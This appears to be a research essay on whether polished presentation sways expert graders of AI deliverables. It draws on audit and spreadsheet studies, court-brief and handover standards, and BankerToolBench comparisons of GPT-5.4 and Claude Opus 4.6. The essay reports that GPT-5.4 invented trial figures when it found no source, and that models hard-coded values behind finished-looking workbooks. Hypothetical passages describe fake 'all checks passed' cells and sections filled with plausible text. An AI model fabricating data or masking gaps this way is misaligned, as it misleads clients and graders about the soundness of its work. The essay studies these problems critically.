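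That result counts against the idea that professionals are easily led by how a document is written, but it concerns slanted emphasis rather than visual polish. Auditors have learned to be suspicious of slant because it suggests that someone is trying to persuade them. A well-aligned table does not raise the same suspicion. Reviewers can also guard against the wrong thing. Tan and Trotman (2003), in *Reviewers' responses to anticipated stylization attempts by preparers of audit workpapers*, tested how well reviewers caught errors in the conclusions and in the documentation when preparers might have dressed up one or the other. Expecting such tricks sometimes helped the reviewers and sometimes hindered them, depending on their rank and their sensitivity to stylisation.

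Length may be harder to guard against. *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees and Reviewers* (Agoglia, Kida and Hanno, 2003) found that a memo's required format influenced both the auditor who wrote it and the auditor who reviewed it. Writers using the format that produced the most evidence also gave the lowest estimates of fraud risk. A follow-up from around 2006, *The Effect of Fraud Assessment Documentation Structure on Auditors' Ability to Identify Control Weaknesses* (Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis), examined whether experienced reviewers could correct for this.

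The researchers recruited 108 auditors from large international firms and paired preparers, who had about four years' experience, with reviewers, who had nearly nine. Everyone received the same 126 pieces of evidence about a client modelled on a real company that had suffered a fraud. Preparers wrote memos assessing how well the client's controls could prevent fraud. Some listed the evidence that supported their assessment, others the main strengths and weaknesses, and others the strengths and weaknesses of each component of the controls. The memos organised by component contained 52 pieces of evidence on average, compared with 21 and 28 for the other two formats.

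The auditors then scored ten features of the client from 1 (very likely to be a problem) to 10 (very unlikely). People who had worked on the actual audit judged four of these to be serious weaknesses. The table shows the average scores for those four, so a higher number means the auditors were more complacent.

| Format of the memo | Pieces of evidence | Preparers | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting evidence only | 21.0 | 3.89 | 4.04 |
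| Strengths and weaknesses | 27.9 | 3.94 | 3.92 |
| Strengths and weaknesses by component | 51.9 | 5.61 | 4.60 |

Preparers who wrote the long memos were clearly too relaxed about the client's weaknesses, although they rated its real strengths about the same as other preparers did. Agoglia and colleagues suggest that the good news diluted the bad. Even a troubled company does most things properly, so a longer memo lists proportionately more good news, and each weakness carries less weight. An AI-made report that surrounds one alarming fact with 40 reassuring ones could have the same effect, even without an attractive layout.

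Reviewers' scores were slightly higher after a long memo, but the differences between formats could easily be chance. When the researchers split the reviewers of long memos by experience, the less experienced half averaged 5.03. The more experienced half averaged 3.79, about the same as reviewers of the shorter memos. Experience with the specific task seems to have cancelled the effect of the long memo.

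This is encouraging, but the study is small. If the formats had equal numbers of pairs, each half contained about nine people. Reviewers also rated their own experience. The format changed which evidence the memo contained, so the study doesn't isolate presentation. Reviewers saw their preparer's scores, and the less experienced ones may have stuck close to them whatever they thought of the memo. The reviewers also had the full case file, whereas a grader of AI work has the reference files but often no complete and reliable account of the right answer.

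### Failed replications and small effects

Some of the more quotable findings about persuasive presentation have failed to replicate. Tal and Wansink (2014) reported in *Blinded with Science* that people believed more strongly in a drug when the text about it came with a trivial chart, supposedly because charts look scientific. Dragicevic and Jansen, in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2018), ran four replications on two crowdsourcing platforms. In the second replication, some readers got a bar chart and the others got an extra sentence repeating the same two numbers, so both groups saw the numbers twice. They could not reproduce the original result, and FORRT's replication record for *Blinded with Science* lists the attempt as failed.

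According to Aviz's summary of *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, the chart seems to have helped people understand how well the drug worked. This matters as much as the failure to replicate, because preferring the version with a chart is not a mistake when the chart makes readers better informed. An experiment that records only the preference can't show whether the chart informed readers or misled them.

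McCabe and Castel claimed in 2008 that a brain scan image made an article about neuroscience more convincing, and other researchers cited the claim about 40 times a year. According to Lumen Learning's *The Replication Crisis*, Robert Michael and colleagues in New Zealand tried to repeat the experiment with 197 people online and found no sign of the effect.

These failures make it unwise to assume that any decoration adds credibility. They don't undermine the halo effect in general, or the finding that legible statements seem truer, but that effect was small to begin with. If polish shifted graders' overall impressions by 0.13 standard deviations, the size of the colour effect, and the perceived gap between two deliverables followed a bell curve, a model level with its rival would go from winning 50% of the time to about 55%. That is enough to reorder a close leaderboard, but far too little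 to explain the 32-point rise in wins and ties from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking. The effect on experts grading real deliverables could be smaller or larger, because an experiment about coloured text can't establish its size.

There are good reasons to expect presentation to have a smaller effect on expert graders. GDPval's graders knew their field, took their time and had to explain their judgments, while the students in the fluency experiment had only a feeling to go on. But these advantages only help with the parts of a deliverable that a grader examines. She is in much the same position as the students when it comes to formulas she doesn't open and citations she doesn't look up. How much she leaves unexamined depends on the length of the work and the time available, and that amount may well grow as models produce longer and more complicated files.

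The evidence on what reduces these effects is also uneven. The audit study and the comparison of website users with specialists both suggest that expertise reduces them. Agoglia and colleagues did not vary how long reviewers had or whether they had to justify their scores, so their results don't show how much either would help. The direct tests are experiments in which researchers plant an error in AI work or remove its formatting, and studies that count what bankers overlooked.

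### When good form stops being evidence of care

Relying on presentation was often sensible when humans did the work, because people who put effort into presentation tended to put effort into the rest. An analyst who labels every axis and aligns every column has usually looked at the numbers more than once, and if a report is full of typos, probably nobody proofread the figures either.

Polish is evidence of soundness only to the extent that it is more common in sound work than in unsound work. Suppose that half of all reports are sound, and that human authors polish 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. A reader can be 80% confident that a polished report is sound. Now suppose that an AI system polishes 95% of its reports whether they are sound or not. Its polish is no evidence of soundness, so her confidence should stay at 50%. If she keeps using the rule she learned from human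 colleagues, she will trust the system's reports far too much. Even if the system were more reliable than the humans, she would have to base her confidence on its track record rather than its polish.

Blinding makes the adjustment harder. A grader who knows that polish means less in AI work still can't tell which reports to discount unless the style reveals their origin. With the numbers above, and equal shares of human and AI reports, she can be about 60% confident that a polished report of unknown origin is sound. That estimate is too high if an AI wrote the report and too low if a human did. An employer who knows which reports came from an AI system doesn't have this problem.

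*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), a study of job applications on Freelancer.com before and after AI writing tools spread, offers evidence that writing can stop being a useful signal once it is easy to produce. Before the tools spread, employers would pay noticeably more for workers whose applications addressed the specific job. Afterwards they wouldn't. Employers had evidently noticed that a tailored letter no longer meant much, so they weren't fooled for long, but they had lost a useful way of finding good people. In a simulated market where written applications reveal nothing, employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. However, an application letter is easier to disregard than a report the client has to use.

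The most cited evidence from offices is a survey about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time employees in the United States. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues published the results in *Harvard Business Review* in September 2025 as *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*. Forty per cent of respondents said they had received workslop in the previous month, and they said they spent an average of just under two hours dealing with each instance.

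The survey shows that many employees think they receive workslop, but it doesn't measure how much they actually receive. Respondents read an unflattering definition and decided for themselves what fit it, and nobody examined the documents. They may have blamed AI for bad work that a colleague wrote without it, and the headline figures don't compare workslop with bad work that people produce on their own. BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells services to companies that worry about how their staff work.

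The survey is also weak evidence that polish deceives people, because respondents could report only the cases they had noticed. If a manager approved a report without noticing that it lacked substance, that report isn't counted in the 40%. Respondents who did notice a problem often needed a lot of time to sort it out. They had to use the work, which gave them a reason to spend that time that a paid grader lacks.

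A grader who judged accuracy by appearance in AA-Briefcase would have ranked GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor in the wrong order. Polish may still have some connection with substance in AI work. Inspecting pages before submission, which was associated with better-looking files on that test, might catch a wrong total as well as a cropped chart.

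## The case that presentation is part of professional quality

People who defend the graders value polish for what it does for the reader, though it may be poor evidence that a deliverable is correct. Someone has to read a workbook or legal brief, check it, perhaps change it, and often send it to someone else. If she can't, the deliverable has failed even if its contents are correct. On this view, marking down a correct but illegible workbook isn't superficial, because the client would have to redo part of the work before using it.

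In *Intro to financial modelling part 8*, published by ICAEW, a British professional body for accountants, a financial modeller tells of a client who looked at a dashboard and called the model behind it the worst he had ever seen. The modeller found nothing wrong with the logic, so he or she grouped related figures, resized the headings and added colour to make the client's main measures stand out. The client was happy, and apparently thought the team had rebuilt the whole model.

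The story supports both sides. The new dashboard was better for the client's purposes. But he had also mistaken a poor layout for poor logic, and a client who makes that mistake might as easily accept a bad model with a good dashboard. Better evidence comes from professions that have written down what good form is and what it is for.

### Layout and colour in financial models

A spreadsheet normally shows results and hides the formulas behind them, so readers rely on layout and labels to understand it, and they often misunderstand it. *Spreadsheet comprehension* (2021) cites a study in which a quarter of managers reported misreading spreadsheets, as did half of those who worked with complex models.

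ICAEW's *Financial modelling code* (2018), which draws on seven existing standards, advises modellers to keep inputs, calculations and results apart and to mark the cells that hold assumptions with a fill colour or a border. Users who can see which cells they may change are less likely to type over a formula. The code also advises giving a value such as a tax rate its own labelled cell instead of typing it into formulas. When the rate changes, the user can edit one cell rather than search the workbook for every place it appears.

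Other conventions speed up checking. If a forecast covers 60 months and every month uses the same formula, a reviewer can inspect that formula once instead of 60 times. A check cell compares two figures that should be equal, such as the two sides of a balance sheet, and displays a warning if they differ. Labels help too. ICAEW's *Intro to financial modelling part 10* describes a very common mistake, using an annual rate in a quarterly model without adjusting it. This roughly quadruples an interest charge, and a reviewer is more likely to notice the mistake if the rate is labeled "per year".

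So good presentation can also make errors easier to find. These conventions should raise *d*, the chance that a grader finds a flaw, and so lower the win rate of a flawed deliverable. If the 2,000 formulas were arranged in 30 consistent blocks, the accountant who had time to check only 20 could cover most of the workbook by checking one formula in each of 20 blocks.

There is less evidence that the conventions work as intended. *Investigating Effects of Common Spreadsheet Design Practices on Correctness and Maintainability* (Kulesz and Zitzelsberger, 2012) tested three of them: keep constants out of formulas, keep formulas simple, and refer only to cells to the left or above. Eighteen people built a spreadsheet for choosing a car, then 28 people each extended one of four of these sheets to cover more cars and a new variable. Following the conventions made no difference to whether the original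 results were correct. But sheets that were correct to begin with and followed the conventions closely tended to give more correct results after other people had changed them. This fits the idea that good form mainly helps the next user, though four starting sheets is a small sample.

Naming cells so that a formula reads "gross profit minus expenditure" instead of a string of cell references, as many guides advise, may even do harm. In *Can Named Ranges Improve the Debugging Performance of Novice Spreadsheet Users?* (McKeever, McDaid and Bishop, 2009), 21 computing students debugged a workbook with named cells and 42 planted errors. They corrected 44% of the errors in formulas, compared with 63% for an earlier group that had the same workbook without names. The two groups did about equally well on other kinds of error, so a difference in ability doesn't easily explain the gap. One explanation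 the researchers considered is that the students trusted the names too much, since even a formula that wrongly multiplied Griffin's pay rate by Hartford's hours read sensibly.

Showing more of the working doesn't always help either. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996), 113 MBA students searched a one-page spreadsheet for eight planted errors and found about half of them. A layout that printed each formula under its result didn't help them find more, although it seemed to reduce false alarms. Professional standards are therefore good evidence of what practitioners want from a workbook, but weaker evidence that any given convention reduces errors.

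### Rules on the form of court briefs

American federal appeals courts regulate the form of briefs, including the colour of the cover. The rule, which appears in the Second Circuit's *FRAP 32. Form of Briefs, Appendices, and Other Papers*, requires a blue cover for the appellant's brief and a red one for the appellee's, presumably so that judges can tell them apart. A brief must lie reasonably flat when open. Ordinary proportionally spaced type must have serifs and be at least 14 points high. A principal brief of more than 30 pages is usually limited to 13,000 words.

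Every federal appeals court must accept a brief that meets these requirements, and a more attractive cover gives a lawyer no advantage. For the most part, form determines only whether the court accepts the brief, and the judges then decide the case on the arguments.

The Seventh Circuit's *Requirements and Suggestions for Typography in Briefs and Other Papers* tells lawyers that good typography "won't make your arguments better" but will help judges grasp and retain them. The judges read about 1,000 pages for each session of oral argument and have to remember what they read. The court recommends typefaces designed for books. It prefers italics to underlining because an underline obscures the tails of letters such as *g* and *p*, which readers use to recognise words.

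The court also calls this a "valuable advantage" for the lawyer, which slightly weakens the view that legibility serves only the reader. Legibility helps the judge, but if only one side's brief is easy to read, the judge may remember that side's points better whatever their merits, which can bias the comparison.

Judge Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit complained in an opinion that display typefaces tire judges' eyes and "make understanding harder", according to a news report excerpted by Seton Hill University (2024). He hoped never to see one of them, Bernhard Modern, in an appellate brief again. The court dismissed the appeal for a reason unrelated to the font. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *AsymaDesign, LLC v. CBL & Associates Management, Inc* (2024), a non-lawyer had signed the notice of appeal on behalf of a company.

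### Structured handover notes in medicine

The best evidence that a standard form can prevent harm comes from hospitals. When doctors hand their patients over to colleagues at the end of a shift, they can easily leave something out. The I-PASS programme gives every handover the same five parts: how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, a list of actions, a plan for what might go wrong, and a restatement by the receiving doctor to confirm that she has understood. If the heading for the contingency plan has nothing under it, both doctors can see a gap that they might miss in free prose.

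*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports on nine hospitals and 10,740 admissions. After the programme began, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable adverse events fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Non-preventable adverse events hardly changed, which suggests that the hospitals weren't simply treating healthier patients. However, the programme also trained doctors and had senior staff observe them, so the handoff form can't account for all of the improvement.

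*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) reports a later study of 32 hospitals. The share of observed sessions in which written handovers usually or always had all five parts rose from 10% to 74%, and harm that doctors attributed to bad handovers fell by 47%. The harm figure is based on the doctors' own reports. Several of the researchers hold equity in a company that sells I-PASS training, but they designed the study before the company existed, and independent statisticians analysed the data.

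Better handover notes don't necessarily improve patient outcomes. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) examined 705 electronic handovers and found that doctors still followed the I-PASS format much more closely 18 months after the intervention than before it. Readmissions and several complications did not change significantly.

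A handover form also changes the content of a note, because a heading for the contingency plan prompts the doctor to write one. A grader would be right to prefer a structured note for that reason, provided that the content is true. The form exposes omissions only if the writer leaves a section blank when she has nothing to put there, so an AI model that fills every section with plausible text would hide what is missing.

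### Functional formatting and decoration

These standards mostly concern features that the reader uses. ICAEW warns modellers that "formatting for formatting's sake is unnecessary". To tell functional formatting from decoration, one can ask whether the intended reader would still want it after learning that it carries no information about correctness.

Suppose a firm's software applies the same house style to every workbook, so that sound and unsound ones look equally good, and the reader knows this. She would still want colour on the input cells to show which ones she can change, as well as units and type she can read for an hour. But if she liked the gradient on the cover page only because it suggested a careful author, it would no longer matter to her.

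The test also applies to the reasons people give for good form. *Financial modeling best practices* (2018), a set of training slides from the Financial Modeling Institute, recommends models that are intuitive, printable and transparent, and says such a model "creates tremendous credibility for the builder". Transparency passes the test because it lets the reader check the work, but credibility gained before anyone has checked the work fails it.

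Some features that look like presentation are actually about correctness. A green cell that reads "all checks passed" is useful because it tells the reader whether the work is correct. If the author typed those words by hand, the cell is worse than no cell at all, and a grader has to click on it to find out. A tidy sheet can also hide faults. ICAEW's *Conditional formatting and spreadsheet review* discusses Excel's IFERROR function, which lets an author replace error messages with a blank or a zero and can mask important errors. A reader who wants correct figures is better off seeing the error message.

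Whether presentation counts as part of quality can depend on who the reader is. Owners selling a company often give possible buyers a glossy brochure, although, as ICAEW points out, cheap stapled pages could hold the same information. The seller wants the gloss because it may impress buyers, but a buyer who knew that the gloss revealed nothing about the accounts might not value it. A grader should probably reward the gloss when standing in for the seller, but not when standing in for the buyer.

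If a passage could be cut without the reader losing anything, it is padding. The same applies to extra sheets and calculations in a workbook. According to the FAST Standard Organisation's *FAST Standard 02c* (2019), another set of rules for modellers, an unnecessarily complicated model is not a good one.

A word limit can't make this distinction. In 2016 the federal courts cut the limit for principal briefs from 14,000 words to 13,000. The First Circuit (2016) explains that the rule-makers now assumed 260 words per page instead of 280, so both limits correspond to 50 pages. Lawyers protested, and Butler Snow's *Pithy Briefs to Become Procedural Mandate* (2016) quotes the president of an association of appellate lawyers, who pointed out that some cases involve complicated facts and law. A brief in such a case may need all 14,000 words, while a simple case may not justify half that many. The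 rule does exclude the tables of contents and citations from the count, so lawyers can make a brief easier to navigate without cutting argument.

Thoroughness doesn't always take longer. In the nine-hospital study, handovers became more complete, but the spoken part still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

### Three ways to score the same pair

Presentation has value, but that doesn't establish how much weight it deserves. A judge may appreciate a legible brief but shouldn't decide the case on it, and a clear handover note doesn't make up for the wrong drug. A grader who gives a single overall verdict can weigh presentation as heavily as she likes, and nobody can tell from the win rate how much weight she gave it. This is the main objection to using the reader's needs as a general defence of expert verdicts.

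Suppose a lender wants a workbook that forecasts whether a small company can repay a loan. One version has labelled tabs, coloured inputs and clear charts, but charges the annual interest rate every quarter, so it wrongly shows the company running out of cash. The other has the right figures in a bare grid with hardly any labels. (The example and all its numbers are invented.)

Ten experts each give one overall preference. Six don't notice the error in the polished workbook, and five of them choose that workbook. The other four notice the error, but one still chooses it because the error is easy to fix. The polished workbook wins six votes to four.

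Next, an examiner who knows about the error scores both workbooks on a weighted rubric. Out of 10, she gives the polished one 5 for correctness and 9 for presentation, and the plain one 10 and 3. If *w* is the share of the weight on correctness, the totals are

polished: 5*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 4*w*

plain: 10*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 7*w*.

The polished workbook wins whenever *w* is below 6/11, or about 55%. *BankerToolBench* also uses a weighted rubric, so its totals depend on the weights chosen.

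Finally, the examiner applies a correctness threshold. A deliverable fails if it has a material error, meaning one that could change the client's decision. The examiner considers presentation only when comparing deliverables that pass.

| Scoring rule | Polished, with the error | Plain and correct | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall preference | 6 votes | 4 votes | Polished |
| Rubric with 50% on correctness | 7.0 | 6.5 | Polished |
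| Rubric with 60% on correctness | 6.6 | 7.2 | Plain |
| Correctness threshold | Fails | Passes | Plain |

The plain workbook wins under the last two rules only because the examiner knows about the error. If she had missed it and given the polished workbook 10 for correctness, it would have scored 9.6 on the 60% rubric. It would also have passed the threshold and then won on presentation. A threshold therefore requires an answer key or a thorough independent check, because graders who are told to be strict about errors can still miss them.

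### How easily someone can repair the work

The best rule depends on what happens to the work after grading. A single overall preference makes sense if the grader has found the serious errors and knows roughly what it would take to fix them. The expert who noticed the interest error had a good reason to choose the polished workbook anyway, because she could divide one rate by four in a minute, while formatting the plain workbook might take her an afternoon. The five who chose it without noticing the error did not have that reason, but their votes counted the same as hers.

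In a weighted rubric, presentation and correctness can offset each other at a fixed rate. That is reasonable if errors and bad formatting both take a fairly predictable amount of time to fix, but much less so if a single error can make the rest of the deliverable worthless.

The threshold is based on the assumptions that a correct deliverable is easy to tidy up and that errors are likely to survive until the client acts on them. The first doesn't always hold. In the prompting experiment by Patwardhan and colleagues, GPT-5 often failed to repair its own slides. Newer models are probably better at this. But structure is harder to add later than colour, and the experiment by Kulesz and Zitzelsberger suggests that people who extend a badly structured workbook may introduce new errors.

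One overall preference may be enough to grade a marketing deck, because attracting attention is much of the deck's purpose. The client can read the whole deck and correct a wrong date before the launch, but someone may have to redo a dull design from scratch. Even so, a false claim about a product's safety should disqualify the deck.

A dosage table needs a threshold because a nurse can't recalculate every dose at the bedside and may act on a wrong figure within minutes, before anyone can correct it. The threshold also has to cover functional formatting. If the table doesn't show whether a dose is in micrograms or milligrams, a nurse could give a patient a thousand times the intended dose even though every number is correct.

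## What investment bankers preferred and what they overlooked

Investment bankers advise companies on buying other companies, selling themselves or raising money. Junior bankers build the workbooks behind that advice, and their seniors change the assumptions as the price and terms of a deal move. A workbook that nobody can change can therefore be useless, even if its layout is professional and its figures are plausible.

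*BankerToolBench*, which Handshake AI published in April 2026, tests whether AI models can do this junior work. It includes the small blinded study in which bankers separately judged formatting, accuracy and overall quality. According to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*, Handshake AI places vetted professionals inside AI companies to help train and evaluate models. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that models still need expert help.

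### A rubric with 150 criteria

The test has 100 tasks. Bankers based each one on a job they had done at their own bank and then completed it themselves, which took five hours on average and up to 21. Most tasks require an Excel workbook, and about half require a PowerPoint deck. The AI model gets the request, a folder of files, and access to market data and company filings.

Bankers also wrote a rubric for each task, with 150 criteria on average. A deliverable passes or fails each criterion, and each has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical). If *w*ᵢ is the weight of criterion *i*, and *p*ᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the score is

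100 × Σ*w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ.

The rubrics grew this long partly because bankers who reviewed the same deliverables pointed out very different flaws. The criteria fall into six categories.

| Category | What it covers | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical correctness | Method, working formulas, key figures | GPT-5.4 (57%) |
| Client readiness and presentation | Formatting, structure, naming, colour coding | Claude Opus 4.6 (63%) |
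| Internal consistency | Names and numbers that match across files | GPT-5.4 (66%) |
| Transparency and auditability | Sources and stated assumptions | GPT-5.4 (53%) |
| Instruction following | What the request specified | GPT-5.4 |
| Risk and compliance | Risks, caveats and legal disclaimers | Claude Opus 4.6 (46%) |

Senior bankers wanted technical correctness to count most and client readiness to count far less. But the AI models worked under standing instructions that "professional formatting and clear structure matter as much as content". Presentation also affects the score. In a sample of 1,356 criteria from 13 tasks, 466 were about client readiness and 354 about technical correctness, though the technical ones generally carry more weight.

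An AI grader called Gandalf marks the work. It opens the files and can run code on them, so it can check whether a cell contains a formula. To test it, two bankers marked the 1,356 criteria independently and a third settled their disagreements. Gandalf matched the settled marks 88.2% of the time, while the two bankers matched each other 84.6% of the time. It tended to err on the lenient side, passing 18.6% of the criteria that the bankers had failed.

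Gandalf is less reliable at grading visual presentation than calculations. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a later version on 2,464 criteria in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, a follow-up from the same company. It made mistakes on 16.1% of the criteria about visual presentation, compared with 7.0% of those about calculations. Three other automated graders also did much worse on visual presentation than on calculations.

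### GPT-5.4 on content, Claude on presentation

GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score of the nine models, 58.1 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.2. The gap was wider on technical correctness, where The Decoder reports 57% for GPT-5.4 and 47% for Claude, but Claude had the best score on client readiness. This split resembles the one OpenAI described between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but it comes from scoring each deliverable against fixed criteria rather than from graders' comments.

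Results also varied by kind of work, with Claude slightly ahead on client and marketing materials (60.3 to 58.8) and well behind on financial modelling (49.0 to 57.5).

The ranking may depend on the tasks and how they were graded. *Evaluating Frontier Agents on End-to-End Investment Banking Workflows* put Claude Opus 4.5 first, with a success rate of 33.8%. That paper appears to describe an earlier version of the study with 175 bankers and eight models. In the April version, Claude Opus 4.5 came fifth. The two versions may have tested different models, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the graders became stricter about Claude's weaknesses.

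### Why typed-in numbers spoil a financial model

Bankers call a number "hard-coded" if someone typed it into a cell where a formula should have calculated it. Suppose a company plans to buy a rival for $5 billion and borrow half of that at 6% a year. The workbook correctly shows $150 million of annual interest. If the price rises to $6 billion and a banker enters the new price, a formula would raise the interest to $180 million and reduce the forecast profit. Hard-coded interest would stay at $150 million, and the workbook would show the new price next to a profit calculated for the old one, with no warning from Excel. The banker also can't see how the AI model arrived at a hard-coded figure, so she has to redo the calculation to check it.

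According to *BankerToolBench*, Claude Opus 4.6's deliverables looked promising compared with other AI models' work, but most of the key values in its financial models were hard-coded. The researchers call this "absolutely unacceptable" in investment banking. Claude Opus 4.5 had the same problem.

One of Claude's workbooks, a valuation of Uber, looks finished because it has numbered sections and shows each cost both in dollars and as a share of revenue. Gandalf found no formulas in it, and the workbook scored 44.

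It also valued Uber's business at $174.7 billion, when the rubric accepted only values within 5% of $84.5 billion. That failure is less clear-cut than the missing formulas. Most of the gap comes from Claude's forecast that Uber's operating earnings would reach about $20 billion in 2031, while the banker who did the task forecast $9.8 billion. The request, as printed in the paper, set the discount rate and several other assumptions but not how fast revenue or costs should grow. Some of what the rubric counts as technical correctness may therefore be agreement with its author's judgment.

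GPT-5.4 hard-coded numbers too, at least sometimes. One task was to build a workbook showing how buying PagerDuty would affect Datadog's earnings per share under three mixes of cash and stock. GPT-5.4 did the calculations in a separate program and pasted the results into the spreadsheet. It had written a function for inserting formulas but never used it. The workbook scored 22.

A weighted score can understate how much damage hard-coding does. If a rubric has 150 criteria with an average weight of 4, failing one critical criterion lowers the score by less than two points out of 100, although other criteria that depend on working formulas would probably fail too. The hard-coding criterion is also crude. Gandalf used it to fail both the Uber workbook, which had no formulas, and one of GPT-5.4's merger models, where Gandalf cited a single typed-in figure for net income.

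The researchers therefore also counted the deliverables that passed every critical criterion, a version of the correctness threshold. GPT-5.4 met this standard on 2% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 on 1%.

### Separate verdicts on formatting, accuracy and overall quality

In the blinded study, bankers compared pairs of deliverables for the same task. For each question, the researchers calculated how often the bankers chose the deliverable with the higher rubric score, leaving out ties.

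| Question | GPT-5.4 against Grok 4 (48 comparisons) | GPT-5.4 against Claude Opus 4.6 (30 comparisons) | Inferred count for Claude | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100.0% | 51.7% | 15 of 29 | 34–69% |
| Accuracy | 97.7% | 82.6% | 19 of 23 | 63–93% |
| Overall | 97.8% | 75.9% | 22 of 29 | 58–88% |

The study gives only percentages. The counts are inferred from them, but with no more than 30 comparisons, each is the only count that matches the published percentage after rounding. The counts imply one tie on formatting, seven on accuracy and one overall. The intervals assume that the comparisons were independent. If several bankers judged the same pair, or one banker judged many pairs, the true uncertainty is larger.

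The comparison with Grok 4 can't separate the effect of formatting from that of content. Grok scored only 31.4 on the rubric, and bankers preferred the formatting of the higher-scoring deliverable every time they chose, so a banker could have picked it from the layout alone, without checking any numbers.

The comparison between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 is more informative because the two models were close. Bankers' choices on formatting matched the rubric score about half the time, as expected by chance. If their overall verdicts had simply followed formatting, the verdicts would also have matched the score about half the time. They matched it in 22 of 29 cases, nearly as often as the verdicts on accuracy did, which counts against a strong presentation effect.

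Bankers preferred the formatting of the lower-scoring deliverable 14 times, but chose the lower-scoring deliverable overall only seven times, with one tie. So in at least six comparisons, they chose the higher-scoring deliverable even though they preferred the other one's formatting.

The counts are consistent with the bankers choosing the deliverable that seemed more accurate whenever they saw a difference. That rule would give 19 overall verdicts for the higher-scoring deliverable and four for the lower-scoring one. If the seven comparisons that tied on accuracy then split three to three with one tie, the results would match the actual totals exactly. If the bankers did follow this rule, formatting mattered at most as a tie-breaker.

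Bankers called seven of the 30 comparisons ties on accuracy but only one a tie overall, so in at least six they chose an overall winner without thinking it more accurate. They may have based those choices on formatting, or on something else, such as completeness.

The same totals are also consistent with formatting playing a larger role, since bankers could have chosen the same deliverable on formatting and overall in as many as 22 comparisons. The researchers could settle this by publishing the three answers for each comparison. The intervals for formatting and overall quality overlap, so part of the difference between them may be chance.

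The percentages don't show which model's formatting the bankers preferred. GPT-5.4 had the higher average score, but Claude scored higher on some tasks, so a formatting verdict that matched the score didn't always favor GPT-5.4. The researchers also compared the formatting verdicts with the overall score rather than the client readiness score. The 51.7% result therefore isn't evidence that the bankers disagreed with the rubric about which deliverable looked better.

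Asking about formatting separately may have changed the overall verdicts. A banker who has just recorded that one deck looks better may find it easier to set appearance aside when she judges the rest. GDPval's graders weren't asked about formatting separately, so presentation could have influenced them more. The study didn't vary the formatting while holding the content fixed, so it can't measure the effect of presentation.

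### What the bankers missed

After the comparisons, the researchers asked the bankers which criteria they might have forgotten to consider. Many acknowledged missing critical checks, such as whether key Excel values came from formulas or were hard-coded. *BankerToolBench* doesn't report how many did, and the question prompted them to look for omissions. Still, the bankers had little reason to admit to a lapse that hadn't happened, especially one involving a basic requirement of their profession.

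The bankers mostly agreed with the rubric about which deliverable was more accurate (82.6%), but by this admission many of them judged only what they could see without clicking on the cells.

The missed checks probably helped Claude, because it systematically hard-coded values in its workbooks. Some of the seven overall verdicts that contradicted the rubric might have agreed with it if the bankers had checked for formulas. In that case, their preferences understated GPT-5.4's advantage, even if they cared far more about accuracy than looks.

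The researchers didn't report whether bankers missed more in the better-looking files, so we can't conclude that Claude's polish stopped them from checking. Another explanation is also plausible.

It takes about a second to click on a cell, so lack of time can't be the whole reason. The bankers may not have thought to look, because human colleagues rarely make this mistake on such a scale. Someone building a forecast in Excel has to calculate the numbers somehow, and a formula is usually the easiest way. An AI model that does its calculations in a separate program can write the results straight into the sheet, as GPT-5.4 did for Datadog. If the bankers assumed the workbook was built the way a human would build it, they might have missed the hard-coded values in an ugly workbook too. To find out, researchers would have to show bankers the same workbook in a plain layout and a polished one.

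Other faults in the models' work are harder to find than hard-coding. For a slide comparing drugs, GPT-5.4 searched for company filings on one drug, found none, and filled in specific trial results anyway. A banker couldn't discover this by clicking on the slide and would have to look for the source of each figure. The researchers suggest that a banker under time pressure might not do that for a lesser-known drug.

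A plausible final answer can also distract a grader from an error in the work behind it. In the merger model with the typed-in net income, GPT-5.4 calculated that buying General Dynamics would raise the earnings per share of RTX, Raytheon's parent company, by 15.2%, close to the 14.5% calculated by the banker who did the same task. But GPT-5.4 left a line out of RTX's balance sheet, so the sheet was out of balance by $1.8 billion, which is one of the first things a reviewer should catch.

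The researchers argue that the missed checks show the need for rubrics, which remind graders what to look for. This argument suits a company that supplies experts to AI developers, but it is reasonable, because a banker has to look at some formulas to mark a criterion about them. The tasks and rubrics are public, so other researchers can repeat the comparison.

### Bankers' ratings of readiness

In a separate exercise, 21 bankers made 172 evaluations of deliverables from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They rated how close each deliverable was to something they would send to a senior colleague. The Decoder gives the results from the paper's chart.

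| Rating | Share of evaluations |
|---|---|
| Sendable as-is | 0% |
| Needs light edits | 13% |
| Needs moderate edits | 19% |
| Needs major rework | 41% |
| Unusable | 27% |

In 55% of evaluations, the banker thought submitting the work unchanged had a more than 99% chance of leading to a bad outcome. Yet in 69%, they would have worked from the AI's output rather than start from scratch. They evidently saw some value in many deliverables they thought needed major rework.

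These models are no longer the best available. Mercor, which sells the services of banking experts, reports in *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* that Gemini 3.7 Flash completes 71.3% of the investment banking tasks in another test, APEX-Agents. According to *BankerToolBench*, those tasks take a person less than an hour and a half on average, and only 17% require a file. High scores on them therefore don't show that newer models build workbooks with live formulas.

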